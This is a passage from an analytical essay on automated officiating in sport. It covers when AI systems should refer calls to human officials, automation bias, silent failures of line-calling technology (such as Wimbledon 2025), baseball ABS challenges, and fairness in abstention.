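The harm from showing the prediction depends on how often it is wrong. Seeing only the model's prediction raised the volunteers' accuracy by 5.1 percentage points on photographs the model got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on those it got wrong. Bondi and colleagues chose the photographs so that the model was right on half of them. If the two effects stayed the same, showing the prediction would improve accuracy overall once the model was right on more than about 63% of the referred cases. When a system refers everything below 80% confidence,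 the model's accuracy on those cases could be above or below 63%, so a designer can't assume that hiding the prediction is always best.

The system could also show its leaning only after the official has formed a view. *Should I stay or should I show? (2026)* describes an experiment by Noti and Chen in which people estimated a defendant's risk before trial. An algorithm showed its score only when it predicted that the score would be more accurate than the person's first estimate. People did better this way than when they always saw the score. In a video review, the official could likewise give a provisional ruling first, which would take a few extra seconds.

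Reviewers who see the machine's suggested answers may add little to them. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave volunteers the questions on which the model GPT-5-mini was least confident. The volunteers answered 28.4% correctly without help and 38.3% when they saw the model's two most likely answers with explanations. The model alone scored 37.7%, so letting it answer everything would have been almost as accurate and much cheaper. Most of the volunteers' gain came on questions that the model had right. Where it was wrong, they improved by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. Trained referees will probably do better on tackles than volunteers did on hard general questions, but a sport should check that its reviewers catch the machine's mistakes.

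Withholding a prediction can also push people towards one answer. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to decide how to treat patients with trouble breathing, who were described in written cases. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and the software made a separate prediction for each condition. One group saw all the predictions. For the other, the software withheld the wrong ones, and a few right ones, with a message that the model "defers to you". The table gives the results for the conditions on which the software's predictions were unreliable.

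| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI shows its predictions | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Deferring removed the unneeded treatments that the bad predictions had caused, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI. Some may have taken the lack of a prediction about a disease to mean that the patient didn't have it, even though they had ticked a box confirming that it didn't mean this. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to compare the groups reliably.

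A refereeing system that answers some questions and abstains on others could have the same effect. If it reports "no offside" and "no holding" but abstains on handball, the VAR may be too ready to conclude that there was no handball. Practice with the system may do more to prevent this than a carefully worded message.

The mix of referred cases can also affect how accurately people judge them. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) reports that systems tend to refer whichever kind of case was rare in their training data. When three systems for reading chest X-rays referred about a tenth of all images, they referred between 38% and 48% of the rare kind. In a second experiment, 226 volunteers sorted 150 referred images of galaxies into two types. Those who received mostly one type were less accurate on that type than those who received a balanced set. This is probably because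 people expect a mixture and doubt themselves when the same answer keeps coming up, though the paper presents this explanation as tentative. A VAR might similarly dismiss some real fouls if nine in every ten referrals were real fouls. Telling officials what mix to expect would be a simple precaution.

Abstaining may have one benefit for experienced officials, who tend to ignore advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 455 people made eight financial decisions. For about half of them, the AI adviser abstained on two of the first six decisions, and everyone received advice on the last two. Among people who rated themselves as experts, 53.3% took the later advice if the adviser had sometimes abstained, compared with 38.2% if it never had. Among the others, the figures were 68.1% and 73.4%,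 a difference that could be due to chance. The adviser was always right and abstained at random, so the experiment measured willingness to take advice, not the ability to tell good advice from bad. Still, it suggests that referees will lose patience with a system that comments on every tackle.

### How officials change when a machine can overrule them

The possibility of review also changes officials' initial calls. This matters for referral because the on-field decision often stands when a review is inconclusive.

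*Human Responses to AI Oversight* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2025) studies tennis umpires before and after players gained the right to challenge calls in 2006. Hawk-Eye was already recording bounces for television at some tournaments before the change, so the researchers could count mistakes from both periods. They combined these records with the results of challenges to work out the umpires' original calls in 698 men's singles matches, 109 of them from before the change.

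The share of wrong calls on balls within 100 mm of a line fell by 1.1 percentage points from 13.9%, or about 8%. This improvement could be due to chance after allowing for differences between points. The change is much clearer on the closest balls, which umpires started to call in more often. The share of wrong calls rose by 8.5 points, or 34%, among balls that landed out by less than 20 mm, and fell by 4.1 points among those that landed in by less than 20 mm.

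Umpires had good reason to worry more about wrong "out" calls once players could challenge. If an umpire wrongly calls a ball in and a player challenges successfully, the challenger wins the point, which is the right result. A wrong "out" call stops the rally, so the umpire then has to decide whether to replay the point or award it, often in front of an angry player. The researchers fitted a model of how umpires trade off attention and embarrassment, and estimated that challenges made umpires care 37% more about wrong "out" calls.

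The shift also removed most of an older bias towards calling close balls out. Before challenges were introduced, umpires called "in" on 42.8% of balls that landed within 20 mm of the line, although about 52% were in. Afterwards they called "in" on 49%, and about 51% were in. But they did not get fewer of these close calls wrong. The comparison includes only seven tournaments from the earlier period, and it assumes Hawk-Eye is correct even for balls a few millimetres from the line. Still, measurement error alone is unlikely to explain a shift this large.

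Baseball umpires seem to have moved towards the machine's zone instead. In *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,114,256 called pitches from 2015 to August 2026, along with 8,447 ABS challenges. They measured every season against the 2026 zone and estimated where umpires switched from calling balls to calling strikes, and how sharply. In 2026 the switch happened closer to the zone than the trend since 2015 predicted, except at the top edge. Its sharpness continued the earlier trend, meaning that umpires' ability to tell two nearby pitches apart had not improved any faster than before.

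The study's error rates give a rough idea of the distance. Within three inches of an edge, umpires used to call 41.9% of fastballs outside the zone strikes, and 15.3% of those inside it balls. In 2026 the figures were 25.0% and 15.4%. If pitches were spread evenly across those three inches on each side, the umpires' boundary lay outside the zone by about

3 × (0.419 − 0.153) = 0.8 inch

before 2026 and by 0.3 inch in 2026. It therefore moved inwards by about half an inch, and the same calculation gives a similar figure for most other types of pitch.

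Challenges may not account for the whole half inch. Part of it comes from the older trend, and MLB introduced a new definition of the zone at the same time as the challenges. A year earlier, MLB had also reduced the leeway in its grading of umpires, which gave them another reason to stop calling strikes outside the zone.

Having a call overturned had a smaller and briefer effect. After ABS changed a ball to a strike, the umpire's boundary at that edge moved outwards for the rest of the game, compared with games in which ABS had upheld the call. After ABS changed a strike to a ball, the boundary seemed to move inwards, but this could be chance. By the start of the umpire's next game, Lee and colleagues could detect neither effect, though they could not rule out a small one. A league that wants umpires to learn from their mistakes will therefore need to do more than correct them publicly, for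 example by reviewing all their close calls after each game.

### Which calls players challenge

A sport could leave referral to the players, who have an incentive to report mistakes that hurt them. Players won 54% of their challenges over the full 2026 season, a respectable rate for decisions made in a second or two, but that figure doesn't show how many wrong calls went unchallenged.

Lee and colleagues looked at 146,725 called pitches on which the side with a reason to object still had a challenge left. When the umpire missed by one to three inches, batters challenged wrong strikes only about 19% to 30% of the time, depending on the distance, while pitchers and catchers challenged wrong balls about 31% to 65% of the time. Even two-inch mistakes, which ABS could correct with near certainty, often went unchallenged.

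Part of the reason is that players don't have the tracking data. Lee and colleagues predicted whether ABS would overturn a call in two ways, one using the pitch's exact position and the other using information available to the players at the time. Challenges followed the second prediction much more closely. In Blum's full-season figures, catchers won 59% of their challenges, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. Differences in what each player can see may also explain this gap.

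Teams will look for better information if the rules let them. Lee and colleagues describe dugouts in the Korean league, where ABS calls every pitch, passing on pitch locations with a numbered board or hand signals. In a challenge system, such signals would make successful challenges depend on how well the team communicates rather than on how well the player judges the pitch.

Incentives matter too. An MLB team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails. Let G be the gain from an overturned call, V the value of keeping a challenge for later, and p the chance of success. A challenge is worthwhile if

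p > V / (G + V)

If the call (G) and the saved challenge (V) are worth the same, the player should be at least 50% sure the call is wrong before challenging. If the call is worth three times as much as the saved challenge, 25% is enough. In the last inning a saved challenge is worth almost nothing, so challenging makes sense even when it is unlikely to succeed.

Players behave roughly this way. In Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis*, which covers the season to about mid-June, ABS overturned 61% of challenged calls in the first inning and 41% in the ninth. It overturned 59% of those on the first pitch to a batter but 38% with three balls and two strikes, when the call decides whether the batter walks or strikes out. Having one challenge left instead of two made only a modest difference in Lee and colleagues' data.

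Players therefore challenge the pitches they believe were called wrong and think are worth the risk. Neither condition depends on how certain the machine's measurement is. If ABS measures a pitch a twentieth of an inch inside the zone, its ruling has about a 38% chance of being wrong, but no player can see that. In MLB the machine's ruling also settles the challenge, so even if a player challenges such a pitch, the doubtful measurement decides it and no official reviews it afterwards.

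If a sport's organisers want people to review a machine's doubtful rulings, the machine's uncertainty has to trigger the referral. Challenges are still worth keeping for cases where the system is confident but wrong. For example, a tracker that has followed the wrong object and places a serve half a metre out will not refer the call, but a player who saw the ball land on the line will object.

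## When the system gives no output or fails unnoticed

When a system produces no output, officials may believe that it has ruled, whereas they know that a case still needs a ruling if the system openly abstains. In live line calling, silence means "in". If the tracking stops, every ball counts as in until somebody notices, so the resulting mistakes all favour whoever hit the ball out.

A working system may also give no output when a ball lands outside the area it covers. The ITF requires top-level systems to call balls out up to at least 2 metres beyond the lines, and lower-level systems up to at least 1 metre. A system that only meets this minimum will make no call on a ball that lands 3 metres long. This rarely matters, because everyone can see that the ball is out.

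Challenge systems are less likely to fail unnoticed. When ABS has no data on a challenged pitch in MLB, the umpire and both teams notice because they are already waiting for an answer. On a tennis court without line umpires, nobody has requested a ruling, so a missing call can go unnoticed.

### Why an umpire trusts the silence

Suppose a chair umpire is 99% sure that a ball landed out, but hears no call. The ITF allows a top-level live system one missed or incorrect call per 12 hours of operation. If a court sees about 400 bounces an hour (a rough guess), that is one bounce in 4,800. A ball that lands in nearly always produces silence, while a ball that lands out produces it about once in 4,800 times. The odds that this ball was out are therefore

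(0.99 / 0.01) × (1 / 4,800) = 0.02

or a probability of about 2%. An umpire who believes the system is working should trust it over their own eyes unless they are more than about 99.98% sure. If the umpire knows that the system is off, the silence is no evidence at all, and the probability that the ball was out goes back to 99%.

An umpire can easily be sure enough about a ball that lands half a metre long, but on closer balls the right decision depends almost entirely on whether the system is running. The calculation also treats failures as isolated, whereas a switched-off camera will miss one ball after another. After one missed call, the umpire should therefore be much more suspicious the next time the system makes no call.

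Umpires may also be out of practice at overruling calls. The rules still allow it, but Open Court argues that umpires have lost the habit of being ready to do so because electronic calls are almost always final.

### Wimbledon, July 2025

Wimbledon replaced its line judges with live line calling in 2025, using more than 450 cameras on 18 courts, according to Reuters' *Tennis-Wimbledon reaffirms faith in technology as umpire in line-calling storm rests* (2025). On 6 July, the tracking was off on part of Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova's side of Centre Court while she was serving to Sonay Kartal at four games all in the first set, and the chair umpire, Nico Helwerth, did not know. AP's *Why is Wimbledon blaming human error for a mistake* (2025) explains that operators shut the system down between matches, and that one of them had done so by accident during this match.

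The system missed three calls in the game, according to the BBC's *'Human error'*. Helwerth made the first two calls himself. On the third, Pavlyuchenkova was one point from winning the game when Kartal hit a backhand long. The system made no call, and Pavlyuchenkova stopped playing. Helwerth halted the match and told the crowd that officials were checking the system "because there was no audio call". After a phone call, he announced that the system had been unable to track the point and ordered a replay. Kartal won the replayed point and then the game. Pavlyuchenkova told Helwerth "they stole the game from me", but she later won the match.

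If Helwerth had called the ball out, Pavlyuchenkova would have won the game at once. Assuming she won 60% of points on her serve, the replay gave her an 88% chance of winning the game. If the silence had counted as "in", she would have lost the point for stopping, and her chance would have been 69%. The replay was therefore much better for her than letting the silence stand, but it left her about 12 percentage points less likely to win the game than an "out" call would have.

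Under the rule the BBC quotes, the chair umpire makes the call when the system fails to, and the players replay the point only if the umpire cannot tell whether the ball was in. Pavlyuchenkova said Helwerth told her after the match that he had seen the ball land out. Sally Bolton, the club's chief executive, assumed he felt he had not seen it properly. The club said he had followed the established process, but that is true only if Bolton's assumption is correct. Kartal thought a replay was the fairest solution.

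Whichever account is right, Helwerth had to decide without knowing that the system was off. Bolton said the review official, who monitors the system from a booth, and the Hawk-Eye official should have told Helwerth. The two earlier missed calls were also a warning, but nobody stopped play to check the system until a player objected.

The club at first said the system had been off for a single point, then corrected this after investigating. It then removed the operators' ability to switch off ball tracking by hand, according to Sky Sports' *Wimbledon officials apologise to players after line-calling technology turned off in malfunction* (2025). The club said this error could not happen again. That may be true, but a power cut or a frozen program could still stop the system from making calls.

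Two days later, the system made an obvious error. AP's *Wimbledon's electronic line-calling system malfunctions in quarterfinal* reports that during a rally between Taylor Fritz and Karen Khachanov, the system treated one of Fritz's ordinary shots as a serve and announced a fault. The umpire stopped play and ordered a replay. A false call interrupts the match, but officials can start correcting it immediately.

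### A visible working signal

Helwerth needed a signal showing whether the system was tracking the ball. The ITF's 2026 standards require a top-level system to let the chair umpire monitor its status or at least be aware of it. When the system replaces line umpires, this information must not distract the umpire from the match.

The signal should be a light that goes out automatically when the tracking data stops, with a separate light for each area of the court. A light that shows only whether the computer has power would have stayed on during the Pavlyuchenkova game, because most of the system was running.

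Software could also check for missing bounces. In most rallies the ball bounces on alternate sides of the net, so if the system records several bounces in a row at one end, either a player is volleying or the tracking has failed. The system could warn the review official, who can see which it is, so that volleying doesn't trigger a false alarm on court.

Grand Slam Tennis' *2026 Official Grand Slam Rule Book* (2026) requires the review official to view at least one test review during the warm-up. Checks before the match are useful, but they would not have caught the failure at Wimbledon, where someone switched the tracking off after the match had started.

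Wimbledon added "out" and "fault" signals to its scoreboards for 2026, according to AP's *Wimbledon introduces video review on six courts for this year's tournament* (2026). Sky Sports' *Wimbledon video review technology will be available on six courts* reports that it did so because fans had struggled to hear the automated calls. The umpire can still see the call if a loudspeaker fails, but if the tracking fails, the scoreboard will be blank, just as it is when a ball lands in. A third message, such as "not tracking", would solve this.

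### What tennis officials do when the system fails

The rule for a system that has stopped working is different from the rule for a single missed ball. Under the ITF's *Duties and Procedures for Officials* (2025), the review official must immediately tell the chair umpire that a live system is down. The match stops, and the review official keeps the umpire and the tournament's supervisor or referee informed of how long the repair should take. The supervisor or referee then decides how, when and where to resume. If the repair will take too long, the options include:

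- suspending or postponing the match
- moving it to another court
- bringing in line umpires, if any are available
- continuing with the chair umpire calling every line.

The ITF's *Fonctions et Procédures des Officiels* (2026), the French edition of the following year's procedures, keeps the same rule. The ITF's technical standards should make long stoppages rare. They require a top-level live system to have a back-up that can restore service within five minutes, and a mid-level system to be able to reset within ten.

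These procedures assign clear responsibilities to named officials, but they work only if the review official notices the failure. At Wimbledon, the officials did not know that part of the system had been down for most of a game, so they applied the rule for a single missed ball. If they had known, they would have stopped the match earlier, and Pavlyuchenkova would not have played a crucial point without line calling.

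The missed-ball rule also puts pressure on the players, because it applies only if the shot ends the point or a player stops play. A player who sees an opponent's ball land long and hears no call must decide at once whether to stop. A player who stops loses the point if the ball was in, and one who plays on can no longer have the mistake corrected if it was out.

The review official can halt a rally with a "Stop-Stop" signal and have an earlier "out" call honoured, but only after confirming that the system was working correctly. This procedure covers calls that came late or that the players didn't hear, but not balls that the system never tracked.

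After the match, Pavlyuchenkova suggested that tennis should use video checks, as football does. Wimbledon introduced video review on six courts in 2026, with no limit on the number of requests. Players can use it to question the umpire's judgement calls, such as whether the ball bounced twice or touched a player, but not to challenge electronic line calls (Reuters, *Wimbledon to introduce video review technology*, 2026). That restriction makes sense when the system has measured the bounce, because a broadcast replay is usually less accurate. But when the system has no data, a replay would be much better evidence than the umpire's memory. The tournament could allow reviews of untracked balls at little cost, at least on the courts that already have the equipment.

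### When the cameras cannot see the ball

A system can run normally and still have no data on a key incident. In June 2020, goal-line technology failed to register a clear goal in the Premier League match between Aston Villa and Sheffield United. The referee received no alert and did not award the goal (Bourne, 2025, *Fault or Future?*), and Villa avoided relegation that season.

Bourne, writing for a law firm, says that something had obstructed the system and "deactivated" it. Obstruction is the better explanation, because this appears to be the blocked-camera error for which Hawk-Eye apologised in 2020. The equipment was presumably working but its view of the ball was blocked, so a light showing that the system was on would not have warned the referee.

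Goal-line technology has the same weakness as live line calling because the referee receives an alert only for a goal. A missing alert can mean that the ball stayed out or that the cameras lost track of it. The system therefore needs a separate "no data" output for each incident. In this case, that output could have alerted the referee that the cameras had lost track of the ball near the line, and the VAR could have checked the replays while play continued.

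Players often block cameras in a crowded penalty area, so an alert for every blocked view would soon become a nuisance. The system could send an alert only when the ball's last known position and speed mean it may have crossed the line. The designer can estimate how often such alerts would occur from recordings of past matches.

A baseball dispute shows what happens when everyone knows there is no measurement. On 19 August 2026, the Baltimore Orioles were tied 3–3 with the New York Yankees when Pete Alonso hit a long ball close to the foul pole. The umpires ruled it foul, which denied Alonso a home run. Baltimore challenged, but the league's replay centre found no clear reason to overturn the call, and the Yankees won 5–3. FanSided's *Pete Alonso controversy is a glaring mistake* (2026) argues that the ruling was probably wrong. However, it also reports that the call looked much closer from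 the camera angle nearest the foul line than in the other replays, which makes this uncertain.

Baltimore's manager asked why the league did not use its ball-tracking data for such calls. This was a gap in the rules rather than a tracking failure, and the officials knew they had to rely on video. The league could close the gap, but ABS's accuracy at home plate is weak evidence of how well cameras can locate a ball high above a foul pole hundreds of feet away. The league would have to test that separately at every ballpark.

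### A correct call that never reached the crowd

The home-plate umpire announces the ABS calls in the Korean league, so the announced call can be wrong even when the system's output is correct. On 14 April 2024, in Daegu, Lee Jae-hak of the NC Dinos threw a fastball over the outer part of the plate. ABS called a strike, but the umpire, Moon Seong-hoon, announced a ball. Bulley (2024), in *Robot ump, human error and a hot mic*, suggests that Moon may have misheard the call, ignored it or lost concentration. The announcement seemed like a normal ruling to anyone without access to the ABS result.

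Tablets in the dugouts showed the ABS results after a delay. The Korea Times' *Baseball league removes umpires from assignments* reports a delay of several seconds. A club official quoted by Bulley said it was between 20 seconds and a minute, because the tablets used the stadium's crowded Wi-Fi. Lee had thrown three more pitches by the time the Dinos' manager, Kang In-kwon, came out to object. That fits the longer estimate better, though Kang may also have taken time to react. The umpires rejected the objection because the rules required it before the next pitch.

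A broadcast microphone then picked up the umpires' discussion. The crew chief, Lee Min-ho, told Moon to say that he had heard "ball", adding, "That's the only way we can get out of this." Moon agreed. Lee announced to the stadium that Moon had heard "ball" through the earpiece, although the ABS monitor showed a strike. He said the original call would stand. The Korea Baseball Organization (KBO), which runs the league, later confirmed that ABS had called a strike and that the mistake was Moon's.

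The Korea Times later reported that the KBO fired Lee and suspended Moon and the third-base umpire, Chu Pyung-ho, for three months without pay. The KBO also gave every club an earpiece that relays each call to the dugout as the umpire hears it. Anyone working in the dugout may wear it. A team that hears a different call from the one the umpire announces can ask for confirmation before the next pitch, or within 20 seconds if the pitch ended the inning.

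The old deadline was reasonable because baseball can't easily undo a pitch after three more have followed, but it could expire before the team had the information it needed to object. A deadline should start when both sides have the result. The KBO achieved this by delivering the information faster, so the pitcher doesn't have to wait for a slow tablet. The rule should also cover a broken earpiece. If a team reports that its device has failed, the umpire could confirm each ABS call with the operator until the team has a replacement.

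The league also gave more power to the ABS official at each game. The Asia Business Daily's *Real-Time Ball Judgment Confirmation Now Possible in Baseball Dugout* reports that ABS staff who notice a wrongly announced call must tell the umpires to correct it, even if neither team has objected. This is the stronger safeguard because checking calls is part of the official's job, while a coach wearing an earpiece may be busy with something else.

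### Keeping a log

The Korean umpires' story was plausible because the monitor showed a strike but not what Moon had heard. They were caught by luck, through the microphone. A log should therefore record both the system's decision and the audio sent to the earpiece, with the time of each. It should also record when anyone switches part of the system on or off. With such a log, Wimbledon could have found within minutes that the tracking had been off for a whole game.

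In tennis, the review official keeps a formal fault log during a tournament. The ITF's 2026 standards give each fault a number of points. The table shows the faults most relevant to missing calls.

| Fault | Points each time |
|---|---|
| The wrong player gets the point | 50 |
| Neither the main system nor the spare tracks the ball, so there is no result | 20 |
| No call or a late call, and the chair umpire steps in | 10 |
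| A late call, and the chair umpire does not step in | 2.5 |
| A light fails on the umpire's or review official's panel | 2.5 |

A top-level system is allowed an average of two points per match over a tournament. If it exceeds that limit, the vendor may receive a strike, and three active strikes suspend the system's classification. On this scale, the three missed calls at Wimbledon would have scored 30 or 40 points, depending on how the official classified the last one. The two main singles draws alone have 254 matches, which allows 508 points. The log is therefore more useful for identifying systems that fail often than for responding to one serious failure.

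It also contains only the faults that somebody notices. To find the others, the ITF can audit a live system by comparing its record of every bounce with synchronised video. The auditors count any bounce that the system failed to detect, even if the ball landed in and making no call was correct. They are right to do so, because the same failure on a ball that landed out would have produced a wrong call.

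However, auditors examine only two matches for a top-level system. The system passes if they find no missed or incorrect calls and fails if they find two or more. If they find one, they examine two more matches, and the system fails if they find another. Assuming two-hour matches and independent errors, a system that just meets the limit of one error per 12 hours would pass 89% of the time. A system with three times as many errors would still pass half the time.

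A fault like Wimbledon's would leave several bounces missing, so the system would fail the audit if the auditors examined that match. But if they chose two of 254 matches at random, the chance of including it would be less than 1%. The vendor can also declare beforehand that the data from some matches is unavailable or unsuitable, and those may be the matches in which the system failed. The ITF could reduce this risk by asking why the data is missing and checking the vendor's explanation against the fault log.

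## Testing whether the procedure treats contestants fairly

Contestants who call a procedure unfair may mean that two teams committed the same foul and got different rulings, that wrong calls hurt some contestants more than others, or that some contestants find it easier to get a wrong call reviewed. A designer should test for each of these problems separately, because a procedure can pass one test and fail another.

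Tossing a coin for every close tackle would spread mistakes evenly across teams, but identical tackles would get different rulings half the time. A line-calling system that places every ball 5 mm too long would make the same call on identical serves, but its mistakes would mostly hurt players who aim close to the line. Even with a tracker that never makes a mistake, a team can be at a disadvantage if only its opponents see a replay before deciding whether to challenge.

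### Identical incidents, different rulings

Suppose a video model says "foul" in 60% of its runs on a certain tackle, and two teams commit identical tackles of this kind. If the model runs once on each, the chance that the teams get different rulings is

2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48

This is almost as inconsistent as tossing a coin. Taking the majority of 11 runs would lower the chance of conflicting rulings to 37%, and taking the majority of 101 would lower it to 4%. The extra runs would not make the ruling more likely to be right.

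Referring the tackle to a person may not help either. If 60% of referees would call it a foul and each incident goes to a different referee, the two teams again have a 48% chance of getting different rulings. With panels of three, the chance is still 46%. A sport that wants similar incidents to get the same ruling therefore has to give reviewers a shared reference, such as a library of past rulings. Some rules deliberately accept inconsistency. Under umpire's call, two batters can face the same ball and get different results, and in a challenge system a wrong call stands if nobody challenges it.

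Repeated runs of one model cannot reveal how much its answers depend on the examples it happened to learn from. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured this by training 101 versions of the same kind of model, each on a different random sample of the same data. They then calculated the chance that two versions agree about a particular person, which they call self-consistency:

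self-consistency = 1 − 2 × B₀ × B₁ / (B × (B − 1))

Here B is the number of versions, and B₀ and B₁ are the numbers of versions that give each output. If 60 of 100 versions output "foul" and 40 output "no foul", self-consistency is 0.52, and two versions picked at random give different outputs 48% of the time.

One test used COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Self-consistency was below 0.7 for about half of the people and close to 0.5 for nearly a quarter, so the predictions for that quarter were essentially arbitrary. Yet average error rates differed little between racial groups, so a check for unequal error would have revealed almost no problem.

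In sport, this problem would appear if a vendor retrained its foul model mid-season and a tackle that was a foul in September became fair in March. Without retraining, the rulings stay the same, but they still depend on which clips were in the training set. A sport probably can't train a hundred versions of a commercial model, but before switching to a new version it can run the old and new ones on the same few hundred incidents and count the rulings that change.

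Cooper and colleagues also used the disagreement to decide when to abstain. Their system took a vote among all 101 versions and ruled only if self-consistency was at least 0.75, which requires a split of about 85–15 or wider. On Old Adult, a standard test set based on census records, single models were wrong 17% of the time on average. The voting system was wrong on 8% of the cases it ruled on, and would have been wrong on close to 40% of the cases it declined.

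The drawback is that the system rules on fewer cases. On COMPAS, the same threshold would make it abstain on almost half of them. A variant that combines models into groups before comparing their answers abstained less often, but it was wrong on 14% of the Old Adult cases it ruled on.

### Is random error good enough?

A common defence of imperfect officiating is that random mistakes affect everyone and even out over a season. Starnews (2026) reports that Korean baseball fans respond similarly to players' complaints about ABS, saying that it applies equally to both teams. The argument has some merit, because a random error favours nobody in particular and gives players nothing to exploit. It is therefore usually better than a systematic error of the same size.

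But random errors even out less than people expect. If 100 wrong calls affect each team over a season, and each call is equally likely to help or hurt, more than a third of teams would finish at least ten calls ahead or behind. With 400 wrong calls, the typical imbalance would double from about 10 calls to about 20, though it would be a smaller share of the total. A cup final may have only one wrong call, and there is no later match to balance it.

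An error shared by both teams can also hurt some players more than others. Oh Ji-hwan of the LG Twins points out in *'If the players hadn't been pushed this far,' KBO's lack of communication* (Kim, 2026) that some batters are better at hitting outside pitches and others inside pitches. If the zone sits further outside on a particular day, batters who rely on inside pitches will struggle. An unnamed club official adds that a pitcher who no longer gets strikes at his best location has to abandon his plan for the game, and that some foreign pitchers lost their jobs because they could not adapt.

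Cooper and colleagues raise a different objection, that arbitrary decisions weaken the legitimacy of the system that makes them. A player who is sent off can reasonably ask what he did that a player who stayed on did not. If the answer is that the model was trained on a different sample of clips, he has good reason to reject the ruling, even if every other player ran the same risk.

How much random error a sport should tolerate depends largely on whether anyone could avoid it. Nobody can remove the last few millimetres of tracking error, and contestants can accept it as they accept an unlucky bounce. But the designer can detect disagreement between versions of a model before the ruling and have the case decided another way, so a sport that lets one version decide anyway should be able to defend that choice.

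### When abstaining widens a gap

Abstention usually reduces errors on average, but it can still leave one group of contestants much worse off relative to another. Suppose a model that calls fouls judges 1,000 incidents in each of two competitions, A and B, and refers the 200 it is least confident about in each to a human.

- In A, the model is right on 900 incidents. It refers 80 wrong calls and 120 right ones, which leaves 780 right out of 800, or 97.5%.
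- In B, the model is right on 800 incidents. It refers 50 wrong calls and 150 right ones, which leaves 650 right out of 800, or 81.3%.

Both competitions have the same referral rate, but letting the model abstain widened the accuracy gap between them from 10 points to 16 on the calls it still decides. The threshold caught 80 of the model's 100 mistakes in A but only 50 of its 200 in B, because the model made the other 150 with high confidence. In B, 25% of the referred calls were wrong, compared with 20% of all calls, so the threshold was only slightly better than random selection at finding mistakes. Even if reviewers corrected every referred mistake, 2% of the final rulings in A and 15% in B would be wrong.

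Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this pattern in five datasets of photographs, X-rays and texts. They chose data on which models tend to learn a misleading shortcut. For example, doctors usually treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It then does badly on patients who have the fluid but no tube, the ones who most need a diagnosis.

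Average accuracy rose in all five datasets as the models abstained more, but accuracy in the worst-performing group rose little or fell. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst when the model ruled only on the half of cases it was most confident about. On a set of celebrity photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell because the model was more likely to be wrong about that group when it was more confident.

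Jones and colleagues compared each model with a hypothetical one that made the same numbers of right and wrong calls but distributed them without regard to group. The worst-performing groups would have done better under the hypothetical model, so abstention was favouring the groups that already had high accuracy.

A model that detects fouls could learn similar shortcuts. If its input includes the broadcast sound, it may learn that a roar from the crowd means a foul. Home supporters roar when an opponent brings down one of their players, so the model could be confidently wrong about fouls on visiting players. It might also be overconfident in a women's or lower-division competition if most of its training clips came from the men's top division.

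In these experiments, Jones and colleagues first made the model about equally accurate for every group, using a training method that concentrates on whichever group the model does worst on. Abstention then improved accuracy in every group. The method requires knowing which group each training example belongs to. Hospitals and banks often lack that information, but in sport the venue, the competition and the home team are known for every clip.

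Later results are more mixed. When Cooper and colleagues let their system abstain on the Old Adult dataset, the share of positive cases it missed differed by 4.1 points between men and women, down from 6.3. On New York mortgage applications, the share missed fell from about 10% in both ethnic groups to 3.3% in one and 2.2% in the other, so the gap grew from 0.7 points to 1.1. Most contestants would probably accept a slightly larger gap if everyone's error rate had fallen by two-thirds. These results are compatible with the earlier ones because this system abstained when many versions of the model disagreed, while Jones and colleagues mainly relied on a single model's confidence.

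The voting system also abstained more often for men than for women on Old Adult. Cooper and colleagues rarely saw such differences in other data, and they consider unequal abstention arguably better than giving one group more arbitrary decisions. In sport, human officials would then decide more of one group's cases, which is an improvement only if those officials are accurate and impartial.

### Who gets wrong calls corrected

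A simple test of access is to count the wrong calls against each contestant that a review could have changed, and see what share the contestant got corrected. Baseball Savant, MLB's statistics site, publishes a version of this for ABS challenges. It counts every incorrect call against a player while his team still had a challenge, and values each in runs. In 2026, catchers recovered an average of 40% of the runs available to them. Jonah Heim recovered 53%, or 14.2 runs out of 26.8. After allowing for failed challenges, he was worth 4.3 runs more than expected, the most of any catcher.

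Teams with good records did not always challenge well. 헤럴드경제 미주판's *ABS 성적표 받아보니…'100승' 다저스는 '낙제', '100패' 에인절스는 '우등생'* (2026), from the US edition of a Korean business newspaper, puts the Los Angeles Dodgers, who won 100 games, at −8.5 runs from challenges, near the bottom of the league. The Los Angeles Angels, who lost 100, were second-best at +14. By the usual rule of thumb that ten runs are worth about one win, the difference is roughly two wins over a 162-game season.

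This inequality is fairly easy to defend, because every team starts with two challenges and judging a pitch well is a skill like any other in baseball. The effect on individuals is harder to justify. The same newspaper reports that Andy Pages of the Dodgers failed so often with his challenges that he was under a "challenge ban". On the batting side, only the batter can challenge a wrongly called strike, so if Pages keeps to the ban, every wrong strike against him stands and counts in his personal record.

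Access to review is unfair when it depends on resources that the rules could equalise. Wimbledon offered video review on only six courts in 2026, and tournaments usually put their leading players on the main courts. A lower-ranked player on an outside court could not contest a double bounce on video. In Korea, before the league gave every club an earpiece, a slow tablet could keep a team from learning about a wrongly announced call until it was too late to object.

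Automatic referral based on the machine's uncertainty avoids much of this problem because contestants don't have to notice anything. But it doesn't catch confident mistakes. In competition B, the model made 150 of its 200 mistakes with high confidence. Players would have to find those mistakes themselves, so a right to challenge would matter more there than in A. Giving both competitions the same number of challenges would not treat their players equally in practice.

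### What human officials bring back

When the system refers a case to a person or lets the original human call stand, human biases can affect the outcome. The Korean league is a good place to measure these biases because ABS replaced its umpires' judgement on every pitch at once. *Who Gains When the Umpire Is a Machine?* compared calls before and after the change on pitches within 5.5 cm of the zone's edge.

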